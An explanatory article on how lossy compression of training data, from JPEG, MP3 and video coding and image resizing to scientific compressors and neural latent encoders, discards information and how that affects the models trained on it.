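# Lossy compression of training data and its effects on the models learned from it

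## What is lossy compression, and why do training sets need it?

Lossy compression makes data smaller in a way that prevents exact recovery of the original, as in JPEG photographs and MP3 songs. Lossless compression, used in ZIP archives, allows the original to be rebuilt bit for bit. A machine learning model learns from a training set, which is a large collection of pictures, recordings, texts or measurements, and almost all of it has been altered before it reaches the model. Phones compress the pictures they take, websites shrink them again, and developers then resize, trim, filter and re-encode what they collect. Most of these steps are irreversible, so the model learns only from the information that remains.

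Lossy compression sometimes discards nothing the model needs. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs has little use for the faint grain in a photograph, and removing the grain may shrink the file by more than half. But a network that analyzes X-rays may need that kind of faint detail. The amount of data lost is therefore a poor guide to the harm, which depends on what was removed, at which step, and what the model had to learn from it.

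### Rate, distortion and what no decoder can restore

A codec is a pair of programs, an encoder that turns an item into a string of bits and a decoder that turns the bits back into an item. Lossless codecs save space by giving shorter codes to more common symbols. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2022) gives the example of Morse code, in which the common letter "e" is a single dot and the rarer "s" is three. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how short such codes can be on average. If a message x occurs with probability P(x), the average of −log₂ P(x) over all messages is the entropy of the source, H, in bits. The best code of the usual kind, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, has an average length between H and H + 1 bits per message. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per flip, so no lossless method can store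 a long run of fair flips in less than one bit each on average.

A lossy codec can use fewer bits than lossless compression allows because its decoder returns a reconstruction that differs from the original. The distortion measures how far the reconstruction is from the original, very often as the average squared difference, and the bit rate is the number of bits used per pixel, per second of sound or per item. In JPEG, for example, the encoder converts the colors into one brightness channel and two color channels, then turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into frequency coefficients. A decoder can reverse both operations. The encoder then scales the coefficients and rounds them to whole numbers. This rounding, a form of quantization, discards information, as does an optional step that stores the color channels at lower resolution. After the rounding, the encoder packs the data losslessly.

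The rate-distortion function, R(D), is the lowest bit rate at which any codec could keep the average distortion at or below D. It depends on the source and the chosen measure of distortion, and a particular codec can only approach it. Coin flips are again the simplest case. Suppose distortion is the share of flips the decoder gets wrong, and the codec may use only half a bit per flip. One simple scheme is to send the first flip of each pair and have the decoder repeat it. The first flip is then always right and the second is right half the time, so a quarter of all flips come out wrong. Shannon's formula for this source is R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. At half a bit per flip, the lowest possible error is therefore about 11 percent, less than half that of the simple scheme.

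For measurements the standard example is a Gaussian source, whose values follow a bell curve with variance σ². With squared error as the distortion, the function, which Purdue University's *Lecture 28* gives in both directions, is R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), or, solved for the distortion,

D = σ²·2^(−2R).

With no bits, the decoder can only return the mean, and the distortion is the full variance, σ². One bit per value reduces it to 0.25σ², two bits reduce it to about 0.06σ², and each further bit divides what remains by four. The first bit removes three quarters of the original error, while the third removes less than 5 percent of it, which partly explains why a file can shrink so much before anyone notices. These figures are lower bounds on distortion, and simple codecs don't reach them. The obvious one-bit scheme records whether a value is above or below the mean, and the decoder returns a fixed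 point about 0.8σ to that side. Course material from Linköping University gives the distortion of a one-bit quantizer as 0.3634σ², about 45 percent above the bound. An encoder can close that gap only by encoding long blocks of values together.

Once an encoder has discarded information, later processing cannot recover it. The formal version is the data processing inequality, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where X is the original, Y is the compressed version, and Z is anything a program computes from Y without further access to X. The mutual information, I, is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, if two different license plates blur into the same pixels, every program that receives only those pixels must treat the two plates alike. Sharpening the picture, saving it in a better format, or passing it to a larger network won't separate them.

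The condition "without further access" matters because a trained network can add information learned from other data. Yang and colleagues describe super-resolution, the enlargement of small pictures, as a learned decoder for a fixed encoder, which is whatever process shrank the picture. Such a decoder adds plausible bricks, leaves and skin texture because it has learned from many other photographs what usually goes there. The result may well be closer to the original than a plain enlargement is, but the added detail is a guess based on typical pictures. Where the original was unusual, the guess tends to replace it with something more ordinary.

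### From source to training set

A photograph loses detail when a phone saves it as a JPEG, and commonly again when a website scales it down and re-encodes it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a current image generator, gives an unusually detailed list of the steps developers take next. Eight filters screen for broken files, pictures too small for training at 256 by 256 pixels, duplicates, inappropriate content, wrong orientation, abnormally low or high information content, captions that match the picture badly, and captions of unsuitable length. Training on the remaining images begins at 256 by 256, which leaves one pixel for every 183 in a 12-megapixel original. The resolution later rises in stages to 2048, and at the 1024-pixel stage a further filter discards heavily compressed images. A website's JPEG setting can therefore determine whether a photograph is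 used at that stage. Finally, a neural network encodes each picture into latents, a compact array of numbers, here on a grid 16 times smaller in each direction.

A recording starts to lose information earlier still, when the recorder measures the sound wave a fixed number of times a second and rounds each measurement. Frequencies above half the sampling rate are not recorded. An MP3 encoder, or a video site's equivalent, then drops more. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (Andersen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes how speech pipelines convert all recordings to one sampling rate and one channel layout and often compute a mel-spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of a few dozen frequency bands in each short slice of time. The table leaves out phase (the exact alignment of the waves) and blurs pitches within the same band.

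Web pages are the exception, because their code arrives exactly as the server sent it. Text extraction first turns the code into plain text, removing the markup, menus, pictures, link addresses and much of the layout. Filters and duplicate removal then drop entire pages. A tokenizer splits the remaining text into tokens, the discrete symbols that a language model takes as input. This step is usually reversible. Finally, the pipeline packs the tokens into sequences of fixed length. This can split a long document, so that the model never processes the two parts together even though every word is still in the training set.

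These steps differ in kind as well as in severity. Underwood, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding The Effectiveness of Lossy Compression in Machine Learning Training Sets*, sort data reduction into methods that leave fewer features per item, methods that leave fewer items, and compression in the narrower sense, which keeps every item and every feature but stores them in less space. The vocabulary is not settled. The same paper calls the dropping of items "probably the most commonly used lossy compression technique" a few lines after putting it in a separate class. The distinction is worth holding on to all the same:

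| What the training set ends up with | Photograph | Recording | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser items | JPEG rounding on the phone and again on the website; scaling to the training resolution; latents | Sampling and rounding in the recorder; MP3; spectrogram bands | Rare: for instance a tokenizer that ignores capital letters |
| Fewer items | Filters for small, duplicate, badly captioned or heavily compressed pictures | Filters for clips that are too noisy or too long | Filters for language and quality; duplicate removal |
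| Fewer features per item | Place, time and camera data; transparency | Stereo channels; phase | Markup, layout, links, pictures |

Some methods could fit in more than one row. Shrinking a picture leaves it with fewer pixels, which a statistician could fairly count as fewer features, but it belongs in the top row because the whole scene is still there in less detail. The distinction matters because the methods in each row damage the data differently. Suppose a developer must fit a collection of photographs into a tenth of the space. Compressing every picture ten times harder makes all of them a little worse, while deleting nine in ten leaves the rest intact but may remove every example of a rare bird.

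Some loss happens only during training and fits none of the rows. Image pipelines commonly take a new random crop of each photograph on every pass through the data, and the pixels outside the crop aren't used in that training step. The file on disk doesn't change, so a later crop can include those pixels.

### Why developers accept the loss

The most obvious reason to compress training data is that large data sets are hard to store and move. Underwood and colleagues report that downloads of the Pile, an 800 GB text collection for language models, caused nearly 320 TB of traffic in a single month on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data sets. That is equivalent to about 400 full copies. Downloading one copy takes nearly two days at the connection speed they assume for developing countries. Scientific instruments can produce far more data. Upgraded X-ray facilities in the United States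 may produce more than 1 TB a second, so a five-minute experiment would yield some 300 TB, which would take about two years to transfer at the same speed.

Lossless compression usually doesn't save enough space on photographs and scientific measurements because their entropy is too high. A 64-bit floating-point number has 52 bits for its fraction. If an instrument is accurate to one part in a thousand, about ten of those bits carry the measurement and the other 42 or so are noise. Noise has no pattern for an encoder to exploit, yet a lossless codec must reproduce it exactly. Noise also limits the compression of photographs, though less severely. If sensor noise fills the lowest two bits of every eight-bit color value, no lossless method can compress the picture by more than four to one, even if everything else in it is perfectly predictable.

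Andersen and colleagues give the sizes for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labeled photographs. The average picture takes 589 KiB uncompressed, 345 KiB in the lossless PNG format and 112 KiB as a JPEG, so PNG saves about 41 percent and JPEG about 81 percent. Lossless compression can save far more on other data. Their set of brain scans shrinks more than fifteenfold under ordinary lossless compression, most likely because so much of each scan is empty background. A lossy file can also be larger than a lossless one. In LibriSpeech, a collection of read English, the average clip takes 397 KiB uncompressed, 226 KiB in the lossless FLAC format and 251 KiB as an MP3, because the user of a lossy codec sets its bit rate, and here it was set high.

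ImageNet is distributed as JPEGs, so a PNG version made by decoding them takes up three times the space but holds no more information about the scenes. Most pictures, songs and videos on the web are also in lossy form by the time a crawler reaches them, and whoever collects them usually has no access to the originals. Kuchnik, Amvrosiadis and Smith (2021) note in *Progressive Compressed Records* that the "raw" images in their own experiments are JPEGs. When an experiment compares compressed training data with uncompressed data, the "uncompressed" data has often already been through a lossy codec.

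Another pressure is speed. Training runs on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and an accelerator that waits for data is an expensive heater. The number of images that storage can supply follows from a short calculation. Reading n images moves n times the mean file size in bytes, and at a given bandwidth that takes n × (mean file size) / bandwidth seconds. Dividing n by the time gives

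images per second = bandwidth / mean file size.

At a given bandwidth, the number of images a training system can load per second depends on their mean file size, because the system reads many images at once. This holds even though Kuchnik and colleagues found that the largest file in ImageNet is more than 500 times the size of the smallest. The mean is 110 kB, so a bandwidth of 1 GiB/s supplies about 9,800 images a second. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, could use over 21,000 a second on one node of Google's TPUv3 accelerators, so the hardware would sit idle more than half the time on that connection. Halving the mean file size would double the supply. Progressive compressed records, a format that lets a training system read only the first part of each image, are designed for this reason.

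The TPUv3 is old hardware. In November 2026 Andersen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger relative, on one newer NVIDIA H100 and reached 2,876 JPEG images a second. At 112 KiB each, that is about 315 MiB/s. The machine's solid-state drive can read 6.7 GB/s, enough for some 58,000 such images a second, and reading from storage took at most 7 percent of the time per batch in any of their tests. For images the bottleneck was the CPU, which has to decode each file and then crop and convert it. With PNG files, which take almost six times as long to decode as JPEGs, the rate fell to 1,547 images a second. With fully uncompressed images it rose to 3,039, less than 6 percent above the JPEG rate, but the files took up more than five times as many bytes. On a single machine with a fast local drive, then, faster reading is a weak reason to make image files small, and there is a much better case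 for files that decode quickly.

Bandwidth becomes a constraint again when many accelerators share one store. The cloud company Nebius reports in *MLPerf® Storage v3.0 results* that, in a September 2026 object-detection benchmark, its storage fed 768 simulated B200s (NVIDIA chips a generation newer than the H100) 341,881 images a second at 102.83 GiB/s. Dividing the bandwidth by the image rate gives a mean file of about 315 KiB, the size that NVIDIA (2026) gives for this workload. Each chip accounts for only about 137 MiB/s. Three-dimensional medical scans, which average about 140 MiB each, need far more bandwidth. In NVIDIA's runs, each simulated B200 took in roughly 5.8 GiB/s, or some 42 scans a second. However, the benchmark replaces the model's arithmetic with a timed pause, so these figures are closer to a chip's potential demand than to what a real pipeline delivers. Andersen and colleagues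 reached 4.7 scans a second in a real pipeline on an H100, which spent most of its time waiting for the processor to prepare the next batch.

Developers who can store and transfer every original file still have one reason to compress their data, which is that long inputs take a lot of computation. Most current generators of text and images are transformers, networks in which every position of the input interacts with every other, so the computation for that step grows with the square of the input's length. A picture of 2048 by 2048 pixels has about 4.2 million positions if each pixel counts as one. Qwen-Image-2.0 represents the same picture on a latent grid of 128 by 128, or 16,384 positions, which is 256 times fewer positions and about 65,000 times fewer pairs of positions. Training a transformer directly on the pixels of large pictures would be too expensive for most developers.

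Text has less need of compression because it takes up so little room. C4, a widely used collection of 365 million cleaned web pages, fills 460 GiB and fits on one ordinary drive. Andersen and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, needs less than 50 KiB of text a second to keep an H100 GPU fully busy. At that rate, one H100 would take almost four months to go through C4 once. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), from the AI company Zyphra, reports that storage can still slow the training of small language models. Shrinking the text would help little, however, because the delay comes from the number of scattered reads, which can be reduced by laying the data out in sequence.

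Developers cut training text heavily to improve its quality and reduce the computation needed for training. A standard estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in training is C = 6PD, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. *MLSYSIM* (Reddi, 2026) includes this estimate among the basic constraints on machine-learning systems. For a model with 3.2 billion parameters, it gives about 19 billion operations per token, and a token of English is about four characters long. Deleting a page of spam therefore frees only a few kilobytes of disk space but saves trillions of operations that would have trained the model to write spam.

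## What do image, sound and video formats throw away?

In JPEG, almost all of the loss comes from rounding the frequency coefficients and from storing color at a lower resolution than brightness. Earlier steps transform the image so that these two steps remove little that anyone would see. MP3 and the common video formats work in much the same way.

### JPEG, step by step

The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values (R, G and B, from 0 to 255) into a brightness value, Y, and two color values. Cb records roughly how blue the pixel is for its brightness, and Cr how red. Ecma International's *JPEG File Interchange Format (JFIF)* (2009) gives the formulas:

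Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Cb = −0.1687R − 0.3313G + 0.5B + 128

Cr = 0.5R − 0.4187G − 0.0813B + 128

The conversion from RGB to YCbCr is mathematically reversible, but the encoder rounds the results to whole numbers. The 16.7 million RGB colors fill only about 24 percent of the possible combinations of Y, Cb and Cr, so on average about four neighboring colors share the same code. The resulting error is small, at most about one level out of 255.

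Chroma subsampling, which reduces color resolution, discards more information. In the most common version, 4:2:0, the encoder keeps every brightness value but only one Cb and one Cr value for each two-by-two square of pixels. Four pixels then need 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 values instead of 12, so the picture goes from three values per pixel to 1.5 before anything else is lost. People rarely notice, because human vision resolves color much less sharply than brightness.

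A pattern of pure red and pure blue stripes, each one pixel wide, shows the loss clearly. Red has a Cb of 85 and a Cr of 255, while blue has a Cb of 255 and a Cr of 107. The encoder averages the two Cb values to 170 and the two Cr values to 181, and the decoder applies those averages to every pixel. The red stripes become a medium purple (150, 24, 150) and the blue ones a darker purple (103, 0, 103). The brightness channel preserves the stripes, but nothing in the file shows which were red.

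The encoder then cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 from every value, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The DCT describes the block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, from completely flat to finely checkered, and gives the strength of each one:

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

Here f(x,y) is the value at column x and row y, and u and v, which run from 0 to 7, measure how fast the pattern changes across and down the block. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 otherwise. The first coefficient, F(0,0), is eight times the block's average. The transform loses nothing except for tiny rounding errors. It is useful because neighboring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so the coefficients for slowly changing patterns are large and most of the others are small.

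Quantization causes most of the loss. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and the decoder multiplies that number by the step size. With a step size of 10, a coefficient of 37 is stored as 4 and decoded as 40. A coefficient of 4 is stored as 0 and decoded as 0, so its pattern disappears from the block. Faint, fine texture consists mostly of such small coefficients.

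Each of the 64 coefficients can have its own step. The JPEG standard, ITU's *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-Tone Still Images* (1992), includes two example tables of steps, based on experiments about what people can see, but does not require their use. The brightness steps range from 10 for a slow pattern to 121 for a fast one, and 51 of the 64 color steps are 99. The step for the finest brightness pattern is also 99, so any coefficient below 49.5 is rounded to zero. A fine checkered texture can therefore vary by almost 12 pixel levels either side of the average and be lost completely. According to ITU, halving all the steps usually makes the result nearly indistinguishable from the source. The widely used libjpeg software halves them at its quality setting of 75 and uses the tables as printed at 50.

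A block from a real photograph, with brightness values between 139 and 163, shows the effect. With the printed table, 58 of its 64 coefficients round to zero. No pixel changes by more than five levels, but the fifth row of the block loses its only sharp edge:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 159 | 160 | 161 | 162 | 162 | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| Decoded | 163 | 163 | 164 | 163 | 162 | 160 | 158 | 156 |

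The drop from 162 to 155 has turned into a gentle slope. Someone looking at the picture would probably see the same gray patch.

The last step is lossless packing. The encoder reads the rounded coefficients in a zigzag from slow patterns to fast ones, so that the zeros form long runs, which take very few bits. The example block shrinks from 512 bits to 31. A progressive JPEG stores the same coefficients in a different order, as a series of passes that starts with a rough version of the whole picture. Kuchnik and colleagues measured that in ImageNet, the first of ten passes takes up about a sixteenth of the average file, and the first five take up about half.

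Saving the file again can add new errors. If a website re-encodes the coefficient that was decoded as 40 with a step of 7, it becomes 42, an error of 5 from the original 37. Encoding the original directly with a step of 7 would have given 35, an error of 2. Cropping between the two saves also moves the block boundaries, so the second encoder rounds a different set of coefficients.

### Resizing and aliasing

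A photograph often loses far more when a pipeline shrinks it to the model's input size than it lost as a JPEG. A smaller grid of pixels can't represent patterns that repeat more often than once every two of its pixels. If the program keeps only every second pixel, these patterns turn into coarser ones that were never in the scene, an effect called aliasing. For example, stripes that repeat every 2.5 pixels become stripes that repeat every 5 pixels of the small picture, or 10 of the original. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) includes an extreme case in which nearest-neighbor resizing, which copies single pixels, turned one 6 by 6 test pattern entirely black in the image library Pillow and entirely white in another library, OpenCV.

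The remedy is to blur the picture before shrinking it. Patterns too fine for the new grid then fade into their average, so the fine detail is still lost, but no false pattern replaces it. Most programs blur and shrink in one operation, by making each new pixel a weighted average of the old ones around it. In the illustrations in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), a blurred photograph and one resized by the common bicubic method look very much alike.

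Libraries still differ in how large an area they average when shrinking a picture. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) reports that Pillow, JAX and PyTorch's anti-aliasing mode average a larger area the more the picture shrinks, and that scikit-image applies a blur matched to the reduction. OpenCV's bicubic and Lanczos methods use an area of fixed size, though its "area" method averages all the old pixels. A fixed bicubic filter uses 4 by 4 old pixels for each new one. When a picture shrinks eightfold in each direction, each new pixel replaces 64 old ones, so the filter ignores 48 of them.

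The differences can be hard to see in ordinary photographs, but according to *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, they can still make a model less robust. They also affect how developers score their models. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) compares the resizing functions used by several implementations of FID, a standard score for image generators, and says that Pillow's anti-aliases with every filter. A popular PyTorch implementation of FID used a different function.

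Even careful averaging can shrink different pictures to the same smaller one, since pixels of 100 and 100 have the same average as pixels of 110 and 90. *Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) uses this to construct pairs of different images that become identical, bit for bit, when Pillow or PyTorch's image library halves their width and height. Such exact matches have to be set up deliberately, however. None of the paper's 200 benchmark pictures had an original size that the models' software would shrink by a whole-number factor such as two.

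Resizing can also change proportions. *OPTED* (2026), a set of eyelid photographs for research on the eye disease trachoma, resizes its crops to 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of many standard networks. The crops are typically 2.5 to 3.3 times as wide as they are high, so resizing shrinks horizontal detail about three times as much as vertical detail.

### Sound: masking and the telephone band

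CD-quality stereo takes about 1,411 kilobits a second, and an MP3 at 128 kilobits a second uses about one-eleventh of that. MP3 compression relies on masking, the tendency of a loud sound to make quieter ones inaudible. Someone who hears a loud tone at 1,000 Hz won't notice a much softer one at 1,100 Hz. Masking is strongest at nearby frequencies, reaches further upward in pitch than downward, and continues briefly after the loud sound stops.

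An MP3 encoder converts short overlapping stretches of sound into frequency coefficients, much as JPEG does with blocks. It uses a model of human hearing to estimate how much noise the rest of the sound would hide in each frequency band. It then chooses rounding steps that keep the rounding noise under that limit, if the bit rate allows. Each bit taken from a coefficient raises the noise by about 6 decibels, so three or four bits per coefficient are enough where the limit is 20 decibels below the signal. A sound entirely below the limit may get no bits. A soft second voice or the echo of a room is therefore most at risk when there is a louder sound in the same band. At low bit rates, encoders also commonly drop the highest frequencies.

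The traditional telephone network discards information by a simpler method. It carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz, with 8,000 samples a second and 8 bits per sample. The 8-bit levels are closely spaced for quiet sounds and widely spaced for loud ones, where listeners tolerate larger errors. This frequency band is enough for conversation, but much of the energy that separates "s" from "f" lies above it, which is one reason people spell out names on the phone. The pitch of most adult voices lies below the band, though listeners can infer it from the remaining overtones. Converting a call to 16,000 samples a second, a common rate for speech models, doubles the number of samples but leaves the upper half of the frequency range empty.

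Many mobile phone codecs describe speech by the settings of a simplified model of the vocal tract and a signal to drive it, and can work with less than 5 kilobits a second. They reproduce music and background noise badly because those sounds don't come from a vocal tract.

### Video: storing the differences

Uncompressed video at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 30 frames a second takes about 746 megabits a second, even after 4:2:0 subsampling. A stream at 5 megabits a second is about 150 times smaller. JPEG-style coding of each frame could not compress video this much at acceptable quality, so video encoders also reuse data from the previous frame, which already contains most of the current one.

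The encoder compresses an occasional frame on its own, without reference to other frames. It divides each frame in between into blocks and searches neighboring frames for an area similar to each block. It records the shift between the two positions, called a motion vector, and subtracts the similar area from the block. It then transforms, quantizes and packs the difference, called the residual, much as JPEG does with a block of an image. When a ball rolls across a lawn, the motion vectors account for most of the ball, and the residual contains its changing shadow and the grass it uncovers. The encoder predicts from decoded frames rather than the originals because the decoder will have only the decoded frames, and using the same ones keeps rounding errors from accumulating.

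If a residual is small, all its coefficients may round to zero, and the decoder copies the earlier area. A slight change from one frame to the next can therefore disappear even when each frame looks sharp. Encoders also usually give the most bits to complete frames and the fewest to frames that no other frame depends on, so a data set of stills taken from a video can mix several levels of quality.

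### Scientific data with a fixed maximum error

The compressors SZ and ZFP let the user set the largest error allowed in any value of data such as temperatures, pressures or particle positions, because the limits of human eyesight can't determine how much error is acceptable in such data.

SZ predicts each number from neighbors that it has already compressed and stores only the prediction error, rounded to a multiple of twice the permitted error. Suppose the limit is 0.01 degrees, the prediction is 15.200 and the true value is 15.273. The difference, 0.073, is 3.65 steps of 0.02. SZ stores a 4, and the decoder returns 15.280, which is off by 0.007. Rounding to the nearest step is never off by more than half a step, or 0.01. In smooth data most predictions are good, so most of the stored numbers are close to zero and compress well. SZ separately stores the values it can't predict.

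ZFP compresses data in small blocks, which hold 4 by 4 by 4 values when the data is three-dimensional. It puts each block's values on a common scale, applies a transform similar in purpose to the DCT, and writes out the coefficients one binary digit at a time, starting with the most significant. It stops once the remaining digits are too small to push the error past the limit. It can instead stop after a fixed number of bits, which makes every block the same size and easy to find on disk but leaves the error without a set limit.

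The guaranteed error limit applies to each value, but not to everything a scientist might compute from those values. If the limit is 0.1 degrees, the difference between two neighboring readings can be off by 0.2 degrees, which is enough to reverse a small temperature gradient. The user still has to know in advance how small a difference matters.

### PSNR and SSIM

For pictures, the most common measure of loss is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between original and decoded values, and compares it with the largest possible value, 255 in an 8-bit picture:

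PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The result is in decibels, and higher is better. The gray JPEG block above has an MSE of 5.2, which gives a PSNR of about 41 dB. The lecture notes *The JPEG standard (ISO/IEC 10918-1)* report a PSNR of 30.09 dB for one test photograph at 0.4 bits per pixel and 21.29 dB at 0.1 bits per pixel. These correspond to typical errors of about 8 and 22 levels.

PSNR depends only on the size of the errors, and not on where they fall or what they look like. The structural similarity index (SSIM) was an attempt to get closer to human judgment. It compares small windows of the two pictures, x and y, and averages the results:

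SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

The formula gives identical pictures a score of 1. Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance (a measure of contrast), and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows, which is high when they get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit pictures, prevent division by values near zero.

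The two measures can give very different results. Making a medium-gray picture 10 levels brighter everywhere gives a PSNR of 28 dB, and so does adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels. But in an area of light texture, with a standard deviation of 5 levels, the brighter version has an SSIM of about 0.997 and the noisy one about 0.52. Most people would also judge the noisy version to be worse.

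Neither PSNR nor SSIM depends on what the picture is for. If an encoder erases a faint texture with a standard deviation of 2 levels, the result still has a PSNR of 42 dB and an SSIM of 0.94. If it wipes out a spot of 10 by 10 pixels in a medical scan of a million pixels, changing each by 50 levels, the PSNR is 54 dB. *OPTED* reports 39.16 dB and 0.9713 for Lanczos resizing, against 38.42 dB and 0.9681 for bicubic. That is about 16 percent less squared error, which is a fair reason to prefer Lanczos, but it doesn't show whether the signs of trachoma survived.

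### Detail that people miss and a model may need

JPEG, MP3 and the video formats are designed on the assumption that detail people barely notice is safe to drop. The evidence for this is good, but it comes from people looking at screens and listening to loudspeakers. The ITU leaves the choice of quantization steps open partly so that applications can adapt them to their displays and viewing conditions. Viewing conditions don't affect a model, which receives numbers, and training can give a faint pattern a large weight if it helps predict the label.

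A model can also detect patterns too faint to see by adding up weak evidence from many pixels. Suppose a material has a texture that raises or lowers each pixel by one level, in a pattern the model has learned, while random noise moves each pixel by about five. No single pixel reveals the texture. Over n pixels, however, the texture's total contribution grows in proportion to n and the noise's only in proportion to √n, so the ratio between them is √n/5. Over a patch of 100 by 100 pixels the ratio is 20, and the texture is almost impossible to miss. But if the encoder has rounded the relevant coefficients to zero in every block, there is nothing to add up, and neither a larger patch nor more pictures with the same loss will help.

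Some working systems depend on such signals. Software that measures a pulse from video relies on a change in skin color of around one level with each heartbeat, which rounding small residuals can easily remove. Forensic programs identify a camera by an invisible pattern of slightly brighter and darker pixels, caused by tiny flaws in its sensor.

Sensitivity to detail that people can't see can also hurt a model, because that detail may predict the labels in a training set by accident. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* reports that removing fine detail can bring a model's behavior closer to that of people. A format designed around human eyesight may therefore discard the right detail for a model that is meant to see roughly what people see.

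## What do neural network encoders throw away?

The designers of JPEG chose what to discard by studying human eyesight. In a neural codec, the encoder and decoder are neural networks, and training determines what they discard, based on the pictures or recordings in the codec's own training set and the measure of error that its developers chose.

### Distortion plus λ times bit rate

Developers train the two networks together to minimize a single number:

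loss = d(x, x̂) + λR, where R = −log₂ P(ŷ)

Here x is the original, ŷ is the array of latents after rounding, x̂ is the decoder's reconstruction from ŷ, and d is the distortion. P is the probability that the codec's statistical model assigns to the latents, and R is the number of bits that a good lossless coder using that model would need to store them. The constant λ sets how much each bit adds to the loss. Suppose that storing the texture of a brick wall takes 200 bits and reduces the distortion by 5. Storing it lowers the loss if λ is below 0.025; otherwise training pushes the encoder to leave it out. Rare patterns have a low probability and so take more bits, which makes the encoder more likely to drop them. This is one way a codec could distort the faces of some racial groups more than others.

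Rounding interferes with training, which works by small adjustments. A small change in a latent usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the loss doesn't show which way to adjust the encoder. Developers get around this by calculating the adjustments as if the rounding weren't there, or by replacing the rounding with random noise during training.

Most image generators use the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its developers usually fix the size of the latent array instead of counting bits, and add a mild penalty that keeps the latents close to a bell curve. *ROAR-VAE* (Yue, Wei et al., 2026) gives this penalty a weight of one millionth. Its distortion measure has three parts: the average pixel difference between the original and the reconstruction, the difference between the features that a vision network extracts from them, and the score from another network trained to tell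 reconstructions from originals. The last two reward convincing texture, even if the individual hairs or leaves are wrong.

### Why generators learn from latents

A color picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. The encoder of Stable Diffusion XL (SD-XL), a widely used image generator, shrinks each side eightfold and produces 4 channels at each position, for a total of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, a ratio of 48 to 1. The encoder of the newer FLUX.1 produces 16 channels on the same 64 × 64 grid, or 65,536 numbers, a ratio of 12 to 1. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a 32 × 32 grid with 64 channels, which also gives 65,536 numbers.

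These ratios compare how many numbers are stored, not how many bits. A pixel value takes 8 bits, and if developers store each latent value in 16 bits, the ratios fall to 24 to 1 and 6 to 1. ImageNet's JPEGs are about a fifth the size of the uncompressed pictures, so a 16-channel latent is almost as large as a JPEG.

Latents mainly save computation, because a transformer compares pairs of positions and a shorter sequence has far fewer pairs. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise that developers have added to the training pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, each of which takes a full pass through the network.

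Shorter sequences can't be the whole explanation, because a model can also read a block of 16 by 16 pixels as one position. In *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the generator Z-Image with the same architecture, data and computing budget, one on latents and one on pixels. The latent version scored higher on two tests of how well pictures match their descriptions, and the pixel version never caught up, even though the experiments used more than 20 billion pairs of images and text. They hypothesize that the encoder has already removed much of the repetition and fine variation, which a pixel model has to learn to deal with while it is still learning what objects look like.

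### Compression, fidelity and ease of learning

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes a trade-off between compression, faithful reconstruction and "diffusability", the ease with which a diffusion model can learn the latents. A smaller latent array loses more detail. Adding channels preserves more detail, but the diffusion model then learns more slowly and produces worse images.

The trouble with extra channels is partly what the encoder puts in them. According to Cai, You and colleagues (2026), in *DA-VAE*, an encoder trained only to reconstruct tends to fill them with noisy leftovers that have little to do with the objects in the picture. Yue and colleagues suggest why a diffusion model would be slow to learn such things. During training it receives a mixture of latents and noise in the proportions 1 − t and t. If the latents vary along some direction with variance ν, the ratio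 of signal to noise in that direction is

(1 − t)²ν / t².

When signal and noise are mixed in equal parts, a feature's signal-to-noise ratio equals its variance, ν. A coarse feature with a variance of 4 is four times as strong as the noise, while a fine one with a variance of 0.04 is 1/25 as strong. The model can detect the fine feature only when there is little noise. Earlier theoretical work also found that diffusion models learn high-variance directions first.

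The Qwen team shrank each side sixteenfold and used 64 channels to make up for it. They added shortcut connections to preserve fine detail and trained the encoder on many documents, slides and posters. They also rewarded latents that matched the features of a vision model, strongly at first and less later on, so that the latents became orderly before the encoder concentrated on detail. The report gives these PSNR values, in decibels, for ImageNet photographs and for the team's own collection of text-rich images, all at 256 by 256 pixels:

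| Encoder | Side reduction, channels | Pixel values per latent value | Photographs | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-3.5 | 8×, 16 | 12 | 31.22 | 29.93 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 8×, 16 | 12 | 32.84 | 32.65 |
| Qwen-Image (the predecessor) | 8×, 16 | 12 | 33.42 | 36.63 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 16×, 32 | 24 | 31.08 | 29.23 |
| Step-Video | 16×, 64 | 12 | 31.54 | 29.62 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 16×, 64 | 12 | 33.42 | 32.81 |

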